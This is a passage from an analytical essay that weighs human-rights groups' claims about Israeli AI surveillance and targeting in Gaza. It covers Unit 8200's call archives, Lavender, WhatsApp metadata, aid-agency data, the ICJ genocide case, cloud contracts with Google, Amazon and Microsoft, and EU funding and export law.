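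The scale of surveillance has grown in recent years. Unit 8200's own servers could store the calls of only tens of thousands of people it had already chosen as suspects. Commercial cloud storage, including Microsoft's, let it keep the calls of the general population, usually for about a month and longer on request. An officer who becomes interested in someone can therefore listen to calls that person made before anyone suspected them.

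According to the intelligence sources Fathallah cites, software transcribes and translates the calls, searches them for keywords and picks out people who sound angry. A separate system, "noisy message", scans text messages between Palestinians in the West Bank and rates how dangerous each one is. Unit 8200 has also used intercepted conversations in training a large language model on roughly 100 billion words of Arabic. Officers would be able to ask it, for example, whether two people had ever met. It was unclear whether the unit had put the model into use.

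Fathallah was rightly sceptical of claims that Israel keeps a huge library of voiceprints, which are templates of people's voices. Several commentators have written this, but she found that they gave no verifiable sources. One of them, a retired general, said in 2025 that the army had collected the voices of about 37,000 people. Lavender reportedly marked the same number of people, so the general may have applied its figure to a different system. If the library exists, searching it for an unknown speaker would carry the same risk of false alarms as searching a crowd for a face.

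Translation software also introduces errors. In one case it mistranslated the Arabic word for "payment" as the grip of a rocket launcher, which nearly put people on a target list. A chatbot that Unit 8200 developed also had trouble with modern slang.

The accounts of arrests are more worrying than the translation errors. One source described a division commander who simply wanted 100 arrests a month in his area. Another said that when the authorities needed to arrest someone without good reason, the stored calls were "where they find the excuse". Better software would not help that person, because almost anyone will say something in a month of phone calls that a hostile listener can use. A complete archive is therefore most dangerous when the authorities decide to arrest someone before they have a reason.

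People also change what they say. A hospital administrator in Gaza avoided calling his brother in case his brother asked whether anyone had fired rockets nearby or Israeli troops had arrived. In a war, that silence can leave a family without the information it needs to escape.

### From surveillance to targeting

7amleh wrote in 2024 that Israel's violations of privacy were "now leading to the automation of killings in Gaza". The evidence for a link between surveillance and killing is stronger for some kinds of data than for others.

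The link between surveillance and targeting is strongest for phone calls. Three intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that officers had used the cloud archive of calls to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Al-Khatib and colleagues presented this as evidence that the calls feed target-generation software such as Lavender. But an officer can listen to a suspect's calls while preparing a strike without any software having used them to score the suspect. Human Rights Watch has cautioned that outsiders cannot fully determine which data Lavender uses.

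The reporting on facial recognition that 7amleh cited describes people who were detained and questioned, not bombed. An officer referred to a "hit list", which is a reason to investigate whether any matches led to strikes but is not evidence that they did.

Individual deaths are even harder to trace. The book describes Jumana, a mother killed with her four-day-old twins in an Israeli airstrike. Her family and colleagues suspected that the army had used AI and phone data and picked the wrong target. Their suspicion is understandable, but survivors cannot tell whether a strike began with an algorithm, an informant or a mistake about the address.

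7amleh's passage on WhatsApp concerns metadata, the record of who communicates with whom, when and from where. WhatsApp encrypts the content of messages, but encryption does not hide when a phone sends or receives something. If the same 12 phones repeatedly receive messages just after a 13th phone sends one, their owners are probably in a group together. This technique, called traffic analysis, requires seeing a large share of a country's internet traffic, which Israel is unusually well placed to do for Gaza.

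7amleh considered the 2021 book by Unit 8200's commander, Yossi Sariel, which gives an example of ratings based on WhatsApp groups, alongside an internal assessment from March 2024. In the assessment, obtained by The Intercept, WhatsApp's security team warned that governments could use traffic analysis to get around the app's encryption. Some employees of Meta, which owns WhatsApp, feared that this was putting innocent people in Gaza at risk.

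An Israeli commander wanted this kind of data, and WhatsApp's engineers thought a government could get it. Neither document shows that Israel collected the data this way or used it in Lavender. But 7amleh treated the exploitation as established when it concluded that Meta's neglect had "contributed to the exploitation of WhatsApp's metadata by Israel".

WhatsApp denied giving any government a backdoor or bulk information. Meta also told The Intercept that the weakness was theoretical and not unique to WhatsApp. The first reply does not address the main concern, because traffic analysis can be done without the company's help. Meta's reply is more relevant, but the weakness could still put WhatsApp users in Gaza at risk even if other apps share it.

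Two years later, Al-Khatib and colleagues called the question of Israeli access to WhatsApp "still unresolved", which is a better description than 7amleh's earlier one. They listed informants, hacking and spyware as other possible routes. An informant who belongs to a group can hand over its membership list without any technical attack. They also wrote that six intelligence officers had said WhatsApp conversations were fed into Lavender, but in the original investigation the WhatsApp example came from Sariel's book, not from the officers.

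### AI in Gaza's aid system

In another chapter of the book, Rawan Yousef examined data collection by aid agencies. Yousef interviewed ten Palestinian and foreign aid workers between December 2025 and January 2026, after sending more than 50 requests. Many organisations did not answer, referred her to headquarters or declined because the subject was too sensitive. The small sample cannot show how common any practice is, and Yousef did not present it as representative.

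Aid workers described AI in two forms. Staff used generative tools informally for paperwork, with little guidance from their employers. Their organisations also ran digital systems to register people, verify their identities, decide who was eligible and report to donors. Yousef noted that many of these systems do not use AI.

In her analysis, people outside Gaza control the categories and lists, while the staff closest to the recipients do the extra work and carry the risk. A family that does not fit the categories, perhaps because relatives have taken in orphaned children, can miss out on aid even though a local worker can see it needs help. The same would be true if the lists were kept in a spreadsheet, so the chapter is better evidence about remote bureaucracy than about AI.

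A hungry person cannot freely consent to handing over personal data in exchange for food, but aid agencies need some record of who has received what, or the strongest and best connected would collect twice. Yousef worries that the data then circulates among donors, contractors and states, in a place where security agencies already collect everything they can. The interviews gave no access to donors' decisions or military databases, so they cannot show whether aid records have reached the Israeli army.

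### Are the tools tested on Palestinians before export?

7amleh has long argued that Israel tests surveillance technology on Palestinians and then sells it abroad. Jalal Abukhater of 7amleh and Basil Farraj of Birzeit University repeated the claim in their introduction to *Digital Domination*. They drew on the book's first chapter, in which Islam Al-Khatib traced how companies rebrand tools developed for the occupation as "public safety" or "cybersecurity" products.

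The best-known version of the argument comes from a book by the journalist Antony Loewenstein, which Chatham House reviewed in *Why Israel tests its spyware on Palestinians* (2023). Loewenstein argues that the technology serves both to deepen Israel's control over millions of Palestinians and to make money.

According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel* (2024), the organisation invited five firms in June 2024 to respond to a media report that made the allegation. None of the five, which included NSO Group, Elbit Systems and the facial recognition company Oosto (formerly AnyVision), replied. The organisation did not ask a sixth firm, Cellebrite, which had already answered a similar allegation. The lack of replies does not confirm the allegation.

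Part of the claim is easy to support, because the army and the industry share people and skills. Companies are so eager to hire veterans of Unit 8200 that the route has a name, the "8200-to-tech pipeline", as Global Voices noted. People also move from industry into the army. Al-Khatib and colleagues described a hub inside the unit, called The Studio, where reservists from technology companies helped soldiers build AI tools for the war. An engineer who spends months making software work on Palestinian phone calls will take what they have learned back to their employer, even if no code or data leaves the base.

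The stricter claim, that companies test a product on Palestinians before exporting it, needs evidence about the order of events. For Pegasus, the public record suggests the reverse order. Researchers found it being used against an activist in the United Arab Emirates in 2016, whereas the infections that Front Line Defenders found on Palestinian phones dated from 2020 and 2021. Earlier use against Palestinians may have gone undetected, but nobody has shown it. Corsight, too, was selling facial recognition before the army used its software in Gaza.

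Contracts letting a company keep checkpoint images, or engineering records showing that it used results from Gaza or the West Bank to improve a product, would settle the question for that product. Without such evidence, it is safer to say that Israeli companies gain experience and a selling point from the occupation than to say that each product began as an experiment on Palestinians.

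## Whom 7amleh wants held to account, and by what means

Suppose an officer bombs a family home after a careless check, using phone records stored on an American company's servers and a drone whose maker has received European grants. Four parties might be held accountable for the deaths, each under different rules.

Israel is responsible to other states for breaches of international law and owes reparation for them. The officer and his commanders could face a criminal trial, where prosecutors would have to prove what each did and knew. The technology company falls under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which call on firms to identify and prevent harm they may be doing, and to help remedy any harm they cause or contribute to. The public funder has to follow its own spending rules, and a state that knowingly helps another break international law can be responsible for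 that help.

7amleh wrote in its September 2024 brief that technology companies "have obligations" under the Guiding Principles, but the principles are not binding, so courts can enforce them only if a national law or a contract gives them force.

7amleh accuses Israel of genocide and war crimes, but it directs most of its practical demands at companies and the European Union and says little about individual commanders. The brief's recommendations call for "accountability mechanisms" but name no officer and ask for no prosecution. This gap is surprising because the testimony about Lavender mostly concerns what particular people approved, which would naturally be tested under criminal law. The International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu and the former defence minister Yoav Gallant in November 2024, but chiefly over starvation and the obstruction of aid, not targeting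 software. Israel rejects those charges and disputes the court's jurisdiction.

### The genocide case against Israel

7amleh opened the brief by stating that the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between states, had ordered measures based on "the plausibility of genocide taking place in Gaza", a finding the court did not make.

South Africa brought the case in December 2023 and asked for provisional measures, which are binding orders that protect the parties' rights until the court decides the dispute. To grant them, the court needs to find only that the claimed rights are plausible and at urgent risk of irreparable harm. In its order of 26 January 2024, the ICJ (2024) held that at least some of the rights South Africa claimed were plausible, including the right of Palestinians in Gaza to be protected from genocide. It added that it did not have to decide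 at that stage whether Israel had violated the Genocide Convention.

A judge does something similar when a tenant asks the court to halt a demolition. The judge considers whether the tenant may have a right to the flat and whether the building would be gone before the trial, but does not yet decide the case.

Joan Donoghue, the court's president at the time of the order, explained the distinction in an interview reported in the BBC's *Former head of ICJ explains ruling on genocide case against Israel*. The misreading was common. According to the BBC's *What did ICJ ruling mean in South Africa's genocide case against Israel?*, it had appeared in UN press releases and the broadcaster's own coverage. But Donoghue spoke in April 2024, five months before 7amleh published its brief, and 7amleh has kept making the mistake. One of its members said in an interview, published as CIVICUS's *The EU cannot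 position itself as a defender of human rights*, that the court had found that the campaign involves "plausible acts of genocide".

The order was still serious. The judges thought at least some of the alleged acts could fall within the convention, and they saw a "real and imminent risk" of irreparable harm. They ordered Israel to prevent genocidal acts, punish incitement, allow aid in, preserve evidence and report back within a month. Fifteen of the 17 judges supported every measure. Aharon Barak, the judge Israel had appointed to the case, joined them on incitement and aid. 7amleh could have described the order accurately without weakening its argument much.

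The brief has a similar problem with the court's May 2024 order on Rafah, which 7amleh described as "citing violations of the Genocide Convention". That order was also provisional, and the court can find violations only when it decides the merits.

Genocide is also harder to prove than an unlawful bombing. The convention requires intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Proof that officers accepted 15 civilian deaths for one junior militant could establish a war crime without establishing that intent.

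Israel rejects the accusation, which its foreign ministry called "morally repugnant" in December 2023. In court, Israel argued that the law of war is the right framework for judging the fighting, that civilian deaths can be an unintended result of lawful attacks in a city, and that its efforts to limit harm and let in aid are evidence against genocidal intent. It said the inflammatory statements South Africa quoted from Israeli officials were misleading or did not reflect government policy. It also invoked its right to defend itself and recover the hostages.

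Israel filed its main written defence in South Africa's genocide case in March 2026 and also used it to contest the court's jurisdiction, according to the South African Presidency's *Presidency notes ICJ order of 21 May 2026*. South Africa now has until 22 November 2027 to reply, and Israel has until 22 May 2029 to answer. Israel had argued that this second round was unnecessary, according to JNS's *International Court of Justice extends timeline in South Africa’s genocide case*. Gilad Noam, a member of Israel's legal team, called the case a "manifest misuse of the Genocide Convention" in a post that Lawrence Nowosenetz quoted on a Times of Israel blog.

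The provisional measures remain binding in the meantime. On 25 August 2026, South Africa gave the judges who monitor them a dossier alleging that Israel has not complied (Xinhua, *South Africa submits dossier to ICJ over Israel's non-compliance with provisional measures*, 2026). Israel says it has taken steps to let aid in and that its actions are consistent with international law (allAfrica, *Israel Has Until 2029 to Answer South Africa's Genocide Case*, 2026).

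Another case at the same court bears more directly on 7amleh's complaints about Europe. Nicaragua has accused Germany of "facilitating genocide" by supporting Israel. In September 2026 Germany asked the judges to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction, according to AFP's *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case* (2026). If the case goes ahead, the judges may have to decide how much a supporting state must know and do before it shares responsibility.

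### Google, Amazon and Microsoft

7amleh's main corporate example is Project Nimbus, the $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. 7amleh quoted Google's position that civilian ministries such as finance, health and education use its commercial platform under the contract. Google denied that the contract was aimed at "highly sensitive or classified military workloads" involving weapons or intelligence.

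7amleh collected several pieces of evidence against this:

- In February 2024 the head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, Gaby Portnoy, said "phenomenal things are happening in battle" because of the Nimbus cloud, but would not give details.
- In May 2024 The Intercept reported on an Israeli procurement document that required two state-owned weapons manufacturers to buy their cloud services from Google and Amazon.
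- In July 2024 Colonel Racheli Dembinski, who ran the army's central computing unit, said the army had turned to Amazon, Google and Microsoft after its own systems became overloaded in late October 2023, before the ground invasion.
- In August 2024 +972 Magazine reported that Amazon supplied military intelligence with a server farm for surveillance data from Gaza, and that officers had used the data to confirm airstrikes.

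Dembinski's account is hard to reconcile with the impression that only civilian ministries use Google's cloud. Google's denial is narrow, so the account does not flatly contradict it, although 7amleh claimed it did. A contract can allow classified work without being aimed at it, and an army does plenty of computing that is neither highly sensitive nor classified, such as payroll and supplies. Portnoy's remark is more damaging because it concerns fighting, but two companies run Nimbus and Portnoy did not say which one had helped.

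The best evidence of a link to airstrikes concerns Amazon, but the denial came from Google. The brief doesn't show that Lavender or the Gospel runs on either company's servers. 7amleh wrote that without such companies Israel would "struggle to operate its extensive data-driven military technologies", citing an opinion article. Dembinski's description of overloaded systems would have been a better source.

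Some Google and Amazon workers share 7amleh's concerns and have protested against Nimbus. The campaign group that organised the protests says Google dismissed 50 people over them.

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli military's Unit 8200 was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. On 25 September 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said Microsoft does not allow its technology to support mass surveillance of civilians. The company continued its other Israeli work, including cybersecurity.

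The decision weakens the argument that a cloud company cannot police what an army does with its services. But Microsoft was reacting to press reports, so its own checks had apparently missed the problem or failed to stop it. The decision may also have had a limited effect on the surveillance, since the army already had other cloud suppliers.

Only a few of the brief's 16 numbered demands on companies concern military work or personal data, because most are about content moderation on social media. The relevant demands, including one that the brief lists separately, are that companies should:

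- commission independent human rights impact assessments, publish them, and carry out the recommendations on a clear timetable
- report openly on their contracts with states, especially with police and armed forces, and have a way to deal with misuse of technology that has a known military use
- guarantee that customers do not use such technology to facilitate war crimes, crimes against humanity or genocide
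- protect users' data so that nobody can use it to put them in danger
- disclose governments' requests for user data.

The demand for a guarantee is the hardest to meet. A cloud provider often cannot read what its customers store, and should not be able to. But it can see which services they buy and how much they use them, prohibit certain uses in the contract, and cut off customers that violate it. A requirement to report on military contracts would be easier to enforce than a promise about every use, and would let outsiders test denials like Google's. The recommendations do not include cancelling Nimbus, which is surprisingly mild for a brief that suggests Google and Amazon may both be complicit in genocide.

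### European money and exports

*How EU Funding and Exports of High-risk AI Systems* (2026) is 7amleh's most detailed attempt to trace public money. The report covers Egypt, Lebanon, Morocco, Palestine and Tunisia, and draws on desk research and two expert interviews. It describes three ways European money or technology reaches the region.

Through its migration funding, the EU pays neighbouring governments to stop people travelling irregularly to Europe. Its main fund for neighbouring countries sets aside roughly 10% for managing migration and forced displacement, and in 2023 and 2024 the EU signed agreements with Egypt, Lebanon, Morocco and Tunisia. Some of the money has gone to biometric systems and traveller screening. 7amleh thinks some of this technology probably uses AI, but the EU has not published enough detail to confirm it. This funding also has little to do with Gaza, because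 it goes to Arab governments rather than Israel.

7amleh's complaint about secrecy is better supported. The European Ombudsman found that the European Commission had signed its 2023 agreement with Tunisia without a formal human rights impact assessment. When the Ombudsman asked for a summary of the internal assessment, the Commission replied that the conclusions were confidential.

EU defence and research funding has gone to Israeli companies and their subsidiaries. The newsroom Investigate Europe found that the European Defence Fund has awarded at least 15 million euros to the Greek company Intracom Defense since Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), a state-owned arms manufacturer, bought it in May 2023. It also found that seven of Intracom's 15 projects under the fund began after the war started. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, and its predecessor have also funded Israeli drone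 companies. XTEND received 50,000 euros in 2020, and Sightec received almost 2.5 million euros for work on delivery drones that can navigate by themselves.

Companies export the technology through ordinary sales. The French company Thales sold electronics for Israeli drones between 2018 and 2023, according to the investigative outlet Disclose. Amnesty International found cameras from the Dutch company TKH in East Jerusalem and thought they were probably part of the city's facial recognition network.

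One large sum in the report fits none of the three routes, because the EU was buying a service for itself. In 2020 Frontex, the EU's border agency, awarded two contracts worth 50 million euros each for drone surveillance of the Mediterranean. One went to Elbit Systems for its Hermes 900, and the other to Airbus and IAI for IAI's Heron. In the CIVICUS interview, 7amleh's representative did not mention Airbus and described the whole 100 million euros as going to the two Israeli companies.

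#### How close is the link?

Funding for a company can help it build a particular weapon or pay for something unrelated. A funder or supplier is most closely linked to an army's use of a product when its money or component went into that product and it had good reason to foresee that use.

Thales's parts come closest to meeting that test, since a drone cannot fly without its electronics. The Frontex contracts also come fairly close, because they paid for flights by drone models that the Israeli military uses in Gaza. But they date from three years before the war and covered surveillance over the sea, so they show support for a product line rather than help with a particular attack.

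The XTEND grant was tiny, but it went towards the company's Skylord drone system, which XTEND had advertised by citing Israel's use of it. In August 2025 the Israeli defence ministry ordered thousands of assault drones from the company. The Sightec grant was much larger and had a civilian purpose, but a drone that can navigate without satellite signals or a radio link is also useful to an army.

The link from Intracom is weaker than the size of the award suggests. The Commission told members of the European Parliament that Intracom owns the results of its projects, that security measures keep sensitive information from IAI, and that exporting the results needs authorisation. If those safeguards work, the money makes an IAI subsidiary more valuable without paying for IAI's drones. The members also asked how often the Commission audits the company, but it did not say.

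The weakest example is Paragon, an Israeli spyware company. The European Investment Fund put 21.2 million euros into a fund that invested in 21 other funds, one of which invested in ten companies including Paragon. If each fund had split its money equally, about 100,000 euros of European money would have reached Paragon, but the real amount is unknown. A public investor should still know if its money is funding spyware, but this sum is little evidence of Europe's contribution to surveillance in Gaza.

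None of these payments has been traced to Lavender, which Unit 8200 built itself, according to 7amleh's brief. The European evidence concerns drones, cameras and spyware. It supports a case that the EU helps sustain companies that supply the Israeli military, but not that the EU paid for the scoring of Gaza's population. In the body of its report, 7amleh mostly writes that such funding "may" amount to complicity, which is a more cautious claim than the report's title makes.

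What the funder knew also matters. The Commission has said that Horizon pays only for civilian applications, but in an answer in October 2025 it acknowledged that others could develop the results into technology with military uses. In the same answer, it said it had concluded that Israel was violating human rights and humanitarian law. A grant awarded after that is much harder to defend than one from 2020.

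#### Gaps in European law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to manage the risks of high-risk systems and make human oversight possible, among other duties. These systems include many used for biometric identification and border control. But the Act applies only to systems sold or used in the EU, or whose output is used there. A European company can therefore export a system it could not lawfully sell at home. 7amleh had already made this argument in a 2024 position paper by A. Abrougui, which warned that EU companies could sell facial recognition, predictive policing and systems for "the automation of warfare" to Israel without adequate safeguards.

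7amleh wants the Act to cover exports. That would help with police cameras, but not with military targeting, because the Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army could run its own version of Lavender without meeting any of the Act's requirements. If lawmakers extended the Act to exports but kept this exclusion, a company could still sell such a system abroad. Israel might also argue that facial recognition at an army checkpoint in Hebron is a matter of national security. The 2026 report discusses the export gap at length but does not address the military exclusion.

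Other European laws cover some of the gap. The 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, can require a licence for surveillance technology if it may serve internal repression or serious violations of humanitarian law. However, it defines cyber-surveillance items as only those specially designed for covert monitoring, which may exclude ordinary street cameras. National governments also decide how strictly to apply the rules. Under separate arms export rules, governments must refuse a licence for weapons or their components if there is a clear risk that the buyer will use them in serious violations of humanitarian law. For drone parts, enforcing those rules would probably do more than amending the AI Act.

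7amleh also wants every exporter of invasive technology, whatever its size, to check for human rights risks. The EU, by contrast, has been moving to cover fewer companies. Its 2024 law on corporate due diligence was to apply to companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above 450 million euros. In November 2025 the European Parliament voted to raise those thresholds to 5,000 employees and 1.5 billion euros, which would exempt most of the technology industry.

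### What the lobbying has changed

7amleh's *2026 Mid-Year Report* (2026) lists a good deal of activity on Europe. In March, a member of the European Parliament asked 7amleh's questions about AI exports at a trade committee session, and in June 7amleh met members from three political groups to arrange further briefings. 7amleh counts the March questions as a success. They put its concerns on the record, but the report mentions no resulting change in export rules.

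In May 7amleh and its partners met in Brussels to discuss how lawsuits could hold technology companies to account. It was 7amleh's first meeting on strategic litigation, and the mid-year report mentions no lawsuit. A court may be able to order a company to disclose contracts and usage records, which 7amleh's reports cannot do. But a lawsuit would also require 7amleh to connect a specific service to a specific injury, and that connection is the weakest part of its evidence on both Nimbus and European funding.

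7amleh has also worked through shareholders. At Meta's 2026 annual meeting, investors proposed a report on how well the company's human rights checks prevent failures in content moderation, with a focus on Gaza. Norges Bank, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, was a notable vote in favour. However, the proposal was about speech on Meta's platforms rather than military use of data.

The clearest corporate change 7amleh reported in the first half of 2026 was at Microsoft, which corrected place names and removed several Israeli labels from its maps of the West Bank. This change resulted from lobbying, but it did not concern targeting or surveillance.

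The most important European proposal was the Commission's, in July 2025, to partially suspend Israel from Horizon Europe. It came eight months before 7amleh published its funding report. The suspension would affect start-ups and small businesses working on technology with possible military uses, such as drones, cybersecurity and AI. It needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so a few large countries can block it even if most members support it. In March 2026 it still lacked that majority. Passing it would not stop the awards to Intracom, which come from the defence fund.

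7amleh's side event at the UN in Geneva dealt with surveillance, legal harassment and online restrictions, but governments discuss weapons in other forums. Their expert group on autonomous weapons, which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, had a mandate to report in 2026, but a treaty limited to those weapons might not cover Lavender. The General Assembly opened a broader discussion of military AI with a resolution in December 2024. That discussion fits 7amleh's concerns better because it can include software that recommends targets as well as weapons that attack them.
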